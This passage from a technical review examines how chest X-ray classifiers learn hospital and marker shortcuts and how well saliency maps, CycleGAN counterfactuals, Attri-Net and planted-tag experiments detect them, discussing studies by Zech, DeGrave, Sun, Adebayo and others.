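Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia classifier that works in one hospital also works in another, which to their knowledge nobody had done for neural networks applied to radiographs. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Sicker patients probably account for part of the gap, since most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines used for inpatients too unstable to travel, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Labelling probably accounts for some of the rest, because the program that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist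 mentioned it only as a possibility.

The researchers trained one DenseNet-121 on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. No patient had images in both the training and test sets. The AUCs were as follows.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
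| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Testing at only the first two hospitals would have given a score of 0.931, but the same model scored 0.815 in Indiana. Even without the Indiana result, the bottom row gives reason to doubt the higher score. Within each hospital, the jointly trained model did about as well as the model trained at that hospital alone, so its extra score must come from comparing patients across hospitals.

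If the test images have the same pneumonia rates as the full collections, about three quarters of all diseased–healthy pairs combine images from different hospitals, nearly always a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. The joint model had an AUC of 0.931 overall but 0.805 and 0.733 within the hospitals, so it must have ranked about 98 per cent of the mixed pairs correctly. Sorting the images by hospital alone, which gives an overall AUC of 0.861, also ranks about 98 per cent of those pairs correctly.

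The joint model also had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, so there is no sign that pooling the data made the model worse at a new hospital, although it did make the internal score misleading. The ranking of the three models in Indiana could be due to chance, because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there and the joint model's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. At a screening threshold set to catch 95 per cent of pneumonia cases in each test set, the joint model correctly cleared 71 per cent of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test, but only 23 per cent in Indiana.

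Hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Each cohort had 5 per cent pneumonia overall, with equal rates in men and women. In the table, the AUCs for sorting by hospital were calculated from the pneumonia rates, and the other AUCs were measured.

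| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Sorting by hospital alone | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model performed better internally when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. This is the study's best evidence that a pneumonia network exploits the hospital's identity, because the researchers deliberately changed that association while holding the overall pneumonia rate fixed. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the most imbalanced Mount Sinai cohort. The experiment also cannot show which feature of the image identified the hospital.

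### The maps explained a different network

To find that feature, Zech and colleagues used their separate network for identifying which hospital an image came from. It was nearly perfect on images from NIH and Mount Sinai and correct for 95.59 per cent of those from Indiana. The study's activation maps explain this network, not the pneumonia model.

The maps use the 7 × 7 grid of the last convolutional layer. For each of the 49 cells, the researchers computed a score Y for every hospital from that cell's activations alone, then turned the scores into a probability:

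P(NIH) = exp(Y_NIH) / [ exp(Y_NIH) + exp(Y_Mount Sinai) + exp(Y_Indiana) ]

In a sample of 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells in each image (range 21 to 49) individually gave a probability of at least 95 per cent that the image came from the NIH. An unadjusted heat map would have highlighted almost the whole image. To make the strongest regions visible, the researchers subtracted the other hospitals' scores from the NIH score in each cell and then subtracted the image's average. The metal token in the corner stood out only after this step.

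Zech and colleagues concluded that the network did not need the token, because subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process or compress their images were enough. They may well be right, but the cell count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a token in the corner can also affect cells some distance away. Covering the tokens and rerunning the network would show whether it needs them.

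Zech and colleagues showed that a network can identify the hospital from the image, with the token among the strongest clues, and that pneumonia networks perform better when the hospital predicts the disease. They did not test whether the pneumonia model recognised the hospital by its token or by something else. DeGrave and colleagues merge the two findings when they cite the study as showing that models can learn to detect pneumonia from spurious differences in text on the radiograph.

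Mount Sinai's inverted images and ward-specific text were also found without heat maps. Another network correctly classified all 6,254 portable test images as inpatient or emergency, but only the manual review revealed the likely reason it could do so.

### COVID-19 classifiers and their two datasets

DeGrave and colleagues (preprint 2020; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2021) explained the diagnostic model itself and then edited radiographs to check the explanation. They started from the observation that many early COVID-19 classifiers were trained on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label perfectly.

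The researchers recreated this situation in Dataset I. Its negative images came from ChestX-ray14 and its positive ones from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 radiographs taken from journal figures and websites. They meant Dataset II to be a fairer case. It combined 96,270 negative images from PadChest with 1,596 positive ones from BIMCV-COVID-19+, and both sets came from the same region of Spain and the same research team.

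Training on Dataset II, the fairer dataset, did not improve generalization. DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on unseen images from the same dataset and 0.76 on Dataset II. Models trained on Dataset II had an average AUC of 0.995 on unseen images from the same dataset and 0.70 on Dataset I. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models trained on Dataset I lost about half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset, and those trained on Dataset II lost about 60 per cent.

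The researchers tested two less worrying explanations for this drop. The first was that large networks are more prone than small ones to learn confounds, but the gap remained when they trained a smaller network and a logistic regression on fixed image features. The second was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Images in journal articles probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish labels rest on laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore relabelled Dataset II to count patients as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The internal AUC was then 0.973 and the external AUC 0.74. This gap was slightly narrower, but external scores varied by about 0.07 between training runs, so the improvement may be noise.

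### Maps and generated images

The expected-gradients maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, which suggests that the models used some real signs of disease. They also frequently highlighted left/right markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources, and annotations such as arrows, which occurred only in GitHub-COVID. In one positive image the brightest regions were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out.

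The arrows are plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the diaphragm and the outline of the heart are part of the patient's anatomy. DeGrave and colleagues argued that radiologists do not routinely use these regions to assess COVID-19 and that the maps probably reflect differences in posture and in the direction of the X-ray beam. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it comes from medical knowledge rather than from the maps.

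The researchers also tested the maps on 100 radiographs that the model had classified as negative. In each image, they replaced the 10% of pixels with the largest attributions with the matching pixels from an average COVID-positive image. In the plotted results, this raised the model's COVID-19 score more than replacing the same number of random pixels did. (One sentence in the supplement states the opposite, apparently by mistake.) The maps therefore identified pixels that, as a group, mattered to the model, but the test does not confirm what any particular bright spot represents.

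A second method produced whole images instead of heat maps. CycleGAN learns to translate between two collections of images that have no matched pairs. One network, G, turns a negative radiograph X into a positive-looking one, and another, F, turns a positive radiograph Y into a negative-looking one. A discriminator D_Y estimates the probability that an image is a real positive radiograph. It tries to raise the following quantity while G tries to lower it:

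L_GAN = E[ log D_Y(Y) ] + E[ log(1 − D_Y(G(X))) ]

A second discriminator does the same for F. On its own, this loss would allow G to return a convincing picture of some other patient. CycleGAN therefore adds a penalty for failing to recover the original after a round trip:

L_cyc = E‖F(G(X)) − X‖₁ + E‖G(F(Y)) − Y‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences. Training took about a week for each dataset on one graphics processor.

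To make a radiograph look COVID-positive, the trained networks clouded both lungs, as a radiologist would expect. They also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. CycleGAN works without a list of suspected features, so an engineer could use these images to discover cues they had never considered, such as border brightness.

CycleGAN is trained without the classifier, so the generated images may show differences between the positive and negative sources that the classifier does not use. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by running the generated images through their classifiers, which reliably gave the opposite diagnosis. They inferred that CycleGAN had altered most of the features that the classifiers use. The flipped predictions show that the changes were together sufficient to reverse the diagnosis, but not how much the marker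 contributed, because the same images also have altered lungs and borders.

### Swapping the markers

To isolate that contribution, the researchers swapped the text markers of one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative radiograph and ran the model again. They measured its output in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is zero when the probability p is one half. They also moved the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, because shoulders tend to sit higher in the positive images. The probabilities in the table are converted from the log odds.

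| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0.99995 | 0.99 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

Swapping the markers changed the log odds by −5.63 in the positive image and by +13.85 in the negative one, which multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the negative image by about a million. Both radiographs had a marker before and after the edit, so the model must have responded to the kind of marker and not merely to its presence. However, no edit moved the predicted probability across 0.5. The positive image kept a probability of 0.99 with the wrong marker, so other features, whether signs of lung disease or further confounds,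 also supported the prediction.

As a control, DeGrave and colleagues made 1,000 random patch swaps, from which they computed an empirical p-value:

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

n is the number of random swaps, and r is the number of those swaps that moved the output further than the marker did, in the same direction. For the positive image they reported p = 0.000999, which is 1/1,001, so r was 0 and no random patch lowered the score more than the marker did. For the negative image p was 0.005, or 5/1,001, so four random patches raised the score more than the marker did. The shoulder edit also had p = 0.005. With 1,000 swaps, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, however large the effect.

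The reported changes and p-values for the marker come from a single pair of radiographs. The random patches come from the same pair, so the p-values rule out that any patch would have had the same effect on those two images. They do not measure how many other patients' predictions depend on the marker, and the main text reports no average over many pairs. The swap demonstrates that the model relies on the marker, in the strict sense, for those two radiographs. The claim that markers matter to the model in general is based on the swap, the maps and the generated images together.

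### Shortcuts that survive an external test

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the beam, to support their warning about confounds that hospitals share. They tested the networks on both datasets, and every AUC was at least 0.949, including those on the external data. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, a classifier that recognises men could score higher on the external test as well as the internal one.

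For this to happen, the confound must also be associated with the disease in the same direction at the new hospital. According to the study's supplementary table, women make up 43.5 per cent of the images in ChestX-ray14 and 35.8 per cent in GitHub-COVID. In Dataset II, they make up 50.9 per cent in PadChest and 43.2 per cent in the positive collection. The direction is the same in both datasets, but the difference is small, and sorting by sex alone would give an AUC of about 0.54 in either.

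The association between beam direction and COVID-19 reverses between the two datasets. In the first, front-to-back images make up 40.0 per cent of the negative images (ChestX-ray14) and 26.0 per cent of the positive ones (GitHub-COVID). In the second, they make up 4.7 per cent of the negative images (PadChest) and 58.1 per cent of the positive ones. Relying on an association learned from one dataset would therefore lower a model's score on the other. Shoulder position may be a better candidate for a confound that holds in both datasets, since DeGrave and colleagues saw similar differences in the average images of both.

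The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at the other hospitals, and some of the remainder could come from confounds that the hospitals share. They measured the drop but did not estimate how much these confounds contributed, if at all.

### Positive and negative patients from the same hospitals

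The obvious remedy is to collect both classes from the same places. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published COVID-19 models on data collected this way. The training set had 20,515 examinations from 25 British hospitals, 8,337 of them positive. Radiographs from before 2019 counted as negative, so the classes may still differ in date. They tested the models on unseen images from the same national database, and also on 11,204 images from Leeds and 852 from Granada, Spain.

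Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. The retrained models scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on the national database, between 0.65 and 0.78 in Leeds and between 0.59 and 0.71 in Granada. Part of the drop in Granada may come from labelling. In the British data, a radiograph counted as positive if the patient had a positive test between 14 days before it and 28 days after it, while Granada allowed only 24 hours on either side.

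Harkness and colleagues then examined correct positive predictions from the best model, which they call Xception Net. Grad-CAM maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. The finer backpropagation maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The researchers described this only as possible reliance on shortcuts, and they did not test it by editing these features out. Their caution is justified because they describe the technique in their methods section as guided backpropagation, which may outline wires and letters whether or not the model relies on them.

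Evidence from the model's errors is mixed. Front-to-back images made up 83 per cent of the positive training examples and 65 per cent of the negative ones, and the model produced more false positives on such images. This is consistent with a shortcut based on beam direction, although patients imaged this way because they cannot stand may also have other lung disease that resembles COVID-19. But in Granada, the model missed 99 per cent of infected patients whose radiographs looked normal, about 94 per cent of mild cases, about 70 per cent of moderate ones and 32.9 per cent of severe ones. If the model relied mostly on a hospital's marker, its miss rate should not depend so strongly on the severity of the lung disease.

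Harkness and colleagues also retrained the top three models on images cropped to a box around the lungs. This removed most annotations but not the tubes and wires inside the box. Performance in Leeds fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.77 for the best model, while two of the three models improved slightly in Granada. The researchers suggest that the cropped models could no longer use shortcuts at the image edge. This fits the results, but the differences are small, and cropping also changes the scale of everything in the image. On patients with other kinds of pneumonia, the cropped version of the best model had an error rate of 0.51, compared with 0.40 for the original, so removing the background did not make it more reliable.

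### Contrast and sharpness

Some confounds affect the whole image, so a heat map has no particular location to highlight. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. Because these properties also affect the lungs, a heat map that was bright there would look reassuring even if the model were responding to sharpness.

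Zhang and colleagues' method examines a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They randomly split 46,894 normal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR into two halves and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart, which they call a detective, can learn only the alteration, since neither half shows disease. To certify a detective, they tested it on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health, a hospital system that had supplied both positive and negative images over the same months. A detective passed if it could not separate positive from negative patients in the original images (AUC near 0.5) but separated them perfectly after the researchers altered one class.

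On COVIDx, a public collection, the certified detectives separated positive from negative images with an AUC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three other collections the AUCs lay between 0.45 and 0.56, and Zhang and colleagues judged these free of both confounds. Their stated criterion for a confound was an AUC significantly different from 0.5, yet the confidence interval for contrast in one of these three collections ran from 0.55 to 0.57, so a weak confound may be present there.

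They then trained a diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images. The first had an AUC of 1.00 internally and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. The second had an AUC of 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The contrast and sharpness of COVIDx could explain the first model's drop, but so could any other difference between its sources, because the detectives show only that the data contain a confound. Nobody tested this explanation by equalising the contrast and retraining the model. The second model's results and the best result in Leeds suggest that an AUC in the high 0.70s is realistic for COVID-19 when both classes come from the same hospitals, and that a score of 0.99 should arouse suspicion.

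### A neck brace

In *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2024) describe a shortcut that a heat map did reveal. Their model, RayDINO, is a transformer with 307 million parameters, trained on about 870,000 unlabeled chest X-rays. For each task, the researchers freeze this network and train a small classifier on top of it. The classifier weights the image patches before making a prediction, and these weights form an attention map.

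For one patient with a broken collarbone, the classifier predicted a fracture, but its attention was mostly on a rigid neck brace. The break, only partly visible at the edge of the image, received little attention. The paper describes the prediction as correct in the text but incorrect in the figure caption. Both descriptions make sense. The patient did have a fracture, so the prediction would count as correct in an accuracy score, but the classifier apparently inferred the fracture from the brace.

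Moutakanni and colleagues suppose that neck braces are more common among patients with fractures, which is plausible, but they give no count. They show attention on the brace in only one image, and they did not remove the brace to see whether the prediction changed, which would have been stronger evidence that the model relies on it.

Their localisation test suggests that such cases would be hard to find by routine inspection. On a Vietnamese dataset where radiologists had drawn boxes around the disease, the patch with the most attention overlapped the right box 52.6 per cent of the time, averaged over diseases. This was about 10 percentage points better than the next-best model. An engineer who checked every map that peaked outside the box would still have to check nearly half of them, and many of those would presumably be imprecise rather than evidence of a shortcut.

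RayDINO learned from images alone. Vision-language models, which learn from radiographs and text together, can also have this problem, as the title of the 2026 paper on real-world shortcuts in MedCLIP indicates.

### How many shortcuts does the same inspection miss?

Published cases cannot show how often inspection misses a shortcut, because researchers usually write up only the inspections that find something. Suppose that a hundred teams each inspect a classifier with the same kind of heat map, and that ten find a shortcut and publish it. The inspections would have missed two shortcuts if twelve of the classifiers had one, or fifty if sixty did, but the ten papers would be the same in both cases.

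Counting how often saliency maps highlight markers does not measure how often the maps are wrong. DeGrave and colleagues sorted 100 radiographs from each dataset by whether the marker was highlighted, not highlighted or absent. An unhighlighted marker is a miss only if the model relied on it in that image, and checking this would require swapping the marker in every image. False alarms are just as hard to count, since a highlighted wire or letter may have had no effect on the prediction.

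To measure how often explanations miss shortcuts, researchers need models whose shortcuts they know before they look at any explanation. The practical way to get such models is to plant a marker in the training data.

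## Experiments with markers planted in the training data

In a planted-marker experiment, researchers paste an artificial tag onto a chosen share of one class in an existing image collection and train a classifier on the result. They then add the tag to test images, or remove it, to confirm that the predictions depend on it. They compute explanations only after this check. Because they know which pixels belong to the tag, they can score how well each explanation highlights it.

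The share of tagged images determines how useful the tag is to the model. Suppose a fraction p of the diseased images have the tag and no healthy image does. A model that uses only the tag ranks every tagged image above every healthy one and ties all the other pairs, so its AUC is

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

This gives 0.60 when 20 per cent of the diseased images are tagged, 0.75 at 50 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent. Even at 20 per cent, every tagged patient has the disease, whereas only 30 per cent of the patients with hospital A's token had pneumonia in the earlier two-hospital example. So planted tags are more reliable signs of disease than most real markers, and an explanation method that fails to detect them is unlikely to do better on a real hospital's token.

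### A tag, bright lines and an occlusion

Sun and colleagues (2023) planted confounds in CheXpert images and trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They tested three confounds separately: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines of the kind foreign material in the beam's path can cause, and a slanting occlusion across the lower part of the image, an artefact they had noticed in many CheXpert radiographs. Each confound appeared on 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive training images and on none of the negative ones. The test images contained the confound in the same proportions, so a good AUC could not show whether the model was looking at the heart.

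The researchers trained two networks, the standard ResNet50 and Attri-Net, which produces a map as part of its prediction. For both networks and all three confounds, the AUC rose with the level of contamination and almost reached 1 at 100 per cent. The researchers explained ResNet50's predictions with guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual images.

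Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the confound's pixels that fall among the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest attributions:

CS = (confound pixels in the top 10%) / (all confound pixels)

If a tag covers 1,000 pixels and 900 of them are in the top tenth of attributions, the score is 0.9. A random map would score about 0.1. The score does not penalize attributions elsewhere, since the model may also be using the heart. A confound that covers more than a tenth of the image cannot score 1. For example, an occlusion over a fifth of the image could score at most 0.5, because only half of its pixels fit into the top tenth.

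The other measure compares a method's maps of the same radiograph with and without the confound. It is the normalised cross-correlation

NCC = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (σₐ σ_b)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the attributions of pixel i in the two maps, ā and b̄ their averages, σₐ and σ_b their standard deviations, and n the number of pixels. Identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps about 0. If adding the tag changes the prediction, the map should change too, so a low correlation is better for a model that relies on the tag. Random noise would also get a low correlation, which is why this measure is useful only alongside confounder sensitivity.

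SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation, so Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking ordinary networks for spurious correlations. SHAP's segments suited the tag much better than the lines, however, and only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way a person could interpret. Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity scores whether or not the training images contained the confound. Sun and colleagues did not test integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, so their poor results for gradient-based methods apply only to guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

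These scores cover only images whose predicted class changed when the researchers added or removed the confound, with at most 100 images per test. The confound therefore mattered in every scored image, but this selection leaves out images where it had a large effect without changing the predicted class. For example, the negative radiograph in DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap would have been excluded at a threshold of one half, because its probability rose to just below that.

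The selection rule also complicates the comparison with uncontaminated training data. Sun and colleagues expect a sensitivity of 0 there, because the model could not have learned the confound. But if they applied the rule at 0 per cent contamination too, as their description implies, an unfamiliar tag or line had changed the diagnosis in every scored image, and some attribution to it would be correct. Some tests at 100 per cent have no score because no prediction changed, which is surprising for models that had supposedly learned to depend on the confound. Sun and colleagues do not explain this result.

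### How Attri-Net works

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, designed Attri-Net to make its predictions from a map. For each disease c, a generator network takes a radiograph x and produces a map M_c(x) of the changes that would make the patient look free of that disease. Adding the map to the radiograph gives a counterfactual image:

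x̂ = x + M_c(x)

As in CycleGAN, the generator trains against a discriminator, which here compares the counterfactuals with real radiographs of patients without the disease. A penalty on the size of the map discourages unnecessary changes. This penalty is twice as heavy for patients without the disease, whose images should need almost no change.

The map then goes to a simple classifier. Attri-Net averages it over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results:

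p(disease c) = σ( Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ × [averaged map]ᵢⱼ )

Suppose only two blocks matter. The average change is −0.4 over the heart, with a weight of −2, and −0.6 over a tag in the corner, with a weight of −5. Multiplying each change by its weight gives contributions of 0.8 and 3.0, so the probability is σ(3.8), or 0.98, where σ is the sigmoid function. If removing the tag brings the corner's change to zero without affecting the heart's, the probability falls to σ(0.8), or 0.69.

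Attri-Net's balanced results probably follow from this design. None of the negative training images contained the planted confound, so the discriminator could easily detect a counterfactual that still had it, and the generator had to erase it. The generator also works pixel by pixel, so it can trace a thin line that SHAP's segments would break up.

Sun and colleagues call models of this kind faithful by definition because the explanation is the decision mechanism, which is true of the step from map to prediction. But the generator that produces the map is a deep network, and nothing in the formula prevents it from responding to a letter in the corner by changing pixels over the heart. The penalty and the discriminator make this less likely but do not rule it out. The map may also show differences between the classes that the classifier does not use, since the generator has to fool the discriminator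 even where the classifier's weights are close to zero. A later version of Attri-Net addresses this second problem by multiplying the map by the classifier's weights before showing it.

The comparison with SHAP also involves two different models, ResNet50 and Attri-Net. In the example images with a confound, SHAP tended to highlight only the confound, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart. The researchers point out that this may reflect a difference between the models rather than between the explanations. An engineer who already has a trained network cannot explain it with Attri-Net and would have to replace it. The loss in accuracy appears small. In the original paper, Attri-Net had a lower AUC than ResNet50 on CheXpert (0.741 against 0.773) but a higher one on the other two chest X-ray collections.

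*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to explain a whole model instead of one prediction. During training, the network learns an average map, called a class centre, for the positive cases of each disease and another for the negative cases. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the cardiomegaly images in CheXpert, and this text was clearly legible in the disease's positive class centre. The network's confounder sensitivity was 0.747, compared with 0.002 for a version trained with guidance to use the centre of the image.

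A class centre helps engineers find an unknown confound because they don't need to choose an image that contains it. But the planted text was presumably easier to see in the average because it was in much the same place each time, and a real lead letter that staff put down in varying positions would blur. The researchers also relied on the earlier study to establish that the model used the text, and reported no new test in which they added or removed it.

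The text also appeared faintly in the class centre for edema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had used only the cardiomegaly label to decide which images to add it to. They attribute this to a correlation between the two conditions. If patients with an enlarged heart often have edema, text on the cardiomegaly images also helps to predict edema. An engineer who saw the text only in the edema map could easily look for the cause in the edema labels by mistake.

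### Hand and knee radiographs with a planted tag

Sun and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues as finding explanations ineffective at identifying spurious correlations. The models in that study classified children's hand radiographs into five stages of bone development, graded arthritis in knee radiographs and identified ten breeds of dog in photographs. The researchers planted a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class, which was the pre-puberty class for the hand radiographs.

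They confirmed reliance with a spurious score. For a confound c planted in class j, it is

score = P( model predicts j after c is added | model did not predict j before )

If a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores were below 0.1 for all three confounds and every class. They trained five models of each kind from different random starts.

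Three measures compare heat maps from these models:

- Known Spurious Signal Detection compares a spurious model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. High similarity is good.
- The Cause-for-Concern Measure compares maps from a spurious and a normal model on images without the tag. High similarity is bad, because an engineer who looked only at untagged images would see nothing unusual.
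- The False Alarm Measure compares maps from a normal and a spurious model on tagged images. High similarity is bad here as well. A variant compares the normal model's map directly with the ideal map of the tag.

Similarity here means the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal map is based on the assumption that a spurious model uses only the tag. But a model with a score of 0.9 could still use the bones, and then a correct map would not perfectly match the ideal one.

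Each cell in the table gives the similarity to the ideal map of the tag, first for models that relied on the tag and then for models that did not.

| Method | Hand radiographs | Knee radiographs | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
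| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For SmoothGrad on knees, the tag stood out almost equally in both cases, and for the gradient on dogs, it stood out slightly more in the models that ignored it. A bright tag in a single map is therefore little reason to conclude that the model uses it.

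Some of these false alarms may reflect a slight but real dependence on the tag. A normal model could still change its answer for up to 10 per cent of images, and the spurious score does not count changes in the output that leave the predicted class the same. But a slight dependence would hardly explain why the maps of normal models matched the tag nearly as well as those of models whose predictions almost always followed it.

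Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity in every column, including for tags the model did not use. This broadly agrees with Sun and colleagues, who found that the method's sensitivity barely depended on the training data. But on hand radiographs, its similarity rose from 0.61 to 0.81 when the model relied on the tag, about the same rise as for integrated gradients and more than for the plain gradient.

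Every method failed on the blurred background. Even when the model relied on the blur, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21 for hands, 0.13 to 0.31 for knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs. Differences in sharpness like those Zhang and colleagues found between COVID-19 collections could be similarly hard to see in heat maps of chest X-rays, although those differences affected the whole image and the planted blur affected only the background.

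### Named concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. Their clinical concepts were the bones and joints that a radiologist would examine. When they included the spurious marker as a concept, a statistical test distinguished the spurious models from the normal ones for tags and stripes, but not for blur. With the clinical concepts alone, the test found no significant difference. TCAV did not falsely flag tags that a model wasn't using, so it is a useful check when a heat map highlights a tag.

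A related method, ACE, looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and clustering them. The segmentation isolated the planted tag in only 25 per cent of the examples tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur. Automatic concept discovery may therefore miss a small marker during segmentation, before testing whether the model uses it.

Influence functions helped detect the confound when the engineer supplied a test image containing it, because more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model was spurious. However, a common quality measure for these rankings, the number of top training images in the same class as the test image, improved when the model was spurious. This is probably because all the tagged training images belonged to one class, so those ranked highly for a tagged test image shared its class. An engineer who relied on this measure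 would have had more confidence in the defective model.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which images the researchers explained. Sun and colleagues describe the spurious correlation in their experiment as unknown, but their sensitivity measure uses the tag's exact location, and they computed it on images that contained the tag. Adebayo and colleagues' measure for known confounds works the same way and gave a similarly encouraging result for visible tags. Adebayo and colleagues are pessimistic about unknown confounds largely because of their results on images without the tag, along with a user study of 200 people.

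One could object that this test is unfair because a faithful map should not show a tag when the image has none. The maps from a spurious and a normal model could then look alike through no fault of the method. The linear model from earlier, with score 2 × lung + 5 × marker − 4, helps to test this objection. We can compare it with a model that has the same lung weight but ignores the marker, using an image with lung = 0.5 and no marker. Each pair of numbers gives the importance of the lung and of the marker.

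| Method | Model that relies on the marker | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 5 | 2 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Expected gradients, 80% of background with marker | 0.4 and −4 | 0.4 and 0 |
| Occlusion with a black patch | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The objection is correct for occlusion and for integrated gradients with a black baseline, which Adebayo and colleagues generally used. Both methods give identical results for the two models, and neither result is wrong. The objection fails for the gradient, which measures the effect of brightening the corner, and for expected gradients, which compare the image with others that have the marker. A faithful explanation can therefore reveal a missing marker, but only if the method tests a change that would introduce it. The gradient may still not help much in a deep network, because slightly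 brightening an empty corner does not produce a letter.

The results on untagged images are also hard to interpret. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, the similarity between the spurious and normal models' maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But maps from two normal models trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and the researchers report no such comparison. The similarity scores also don't show which of two dissimilar maps belongs to the defective model.

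Even where the objection holds and the explanation method is not at fault, the engineer still has to find a tagged image. If 10 per cent of patients have the disease and 20 per cent of those have the tag, 2 per cent of all images are tagged. An engineer who examines 50 random maps then has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no tag. Examining maps from 50 diseased patients instead reduces that chance to about 1 in 70,000. Choosing images from every class and every hospital is therefore an easy precaution, though the engineer must still notice that the highlighted tag is suspicious.

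*What is Missing?* (2026) generalises the problem to any concept whose absence is evidence for a class. Images of that class usually lack the concept, so standard attributions, which explain the class on its own images, will rarely show it. The paper proposes also computing attributions for the class on images from other classes. For a planted tag, this means explaining the "no cardiomegaly" output on a tagged cardiomegaly image, where the tag should appear as evidence against that output.

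### A classifier that reads the explanations

Maps of untagged images may contain traces of the shortcut that people cannot see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by training a second classifier on the explanations. They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, not radiographs, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class.

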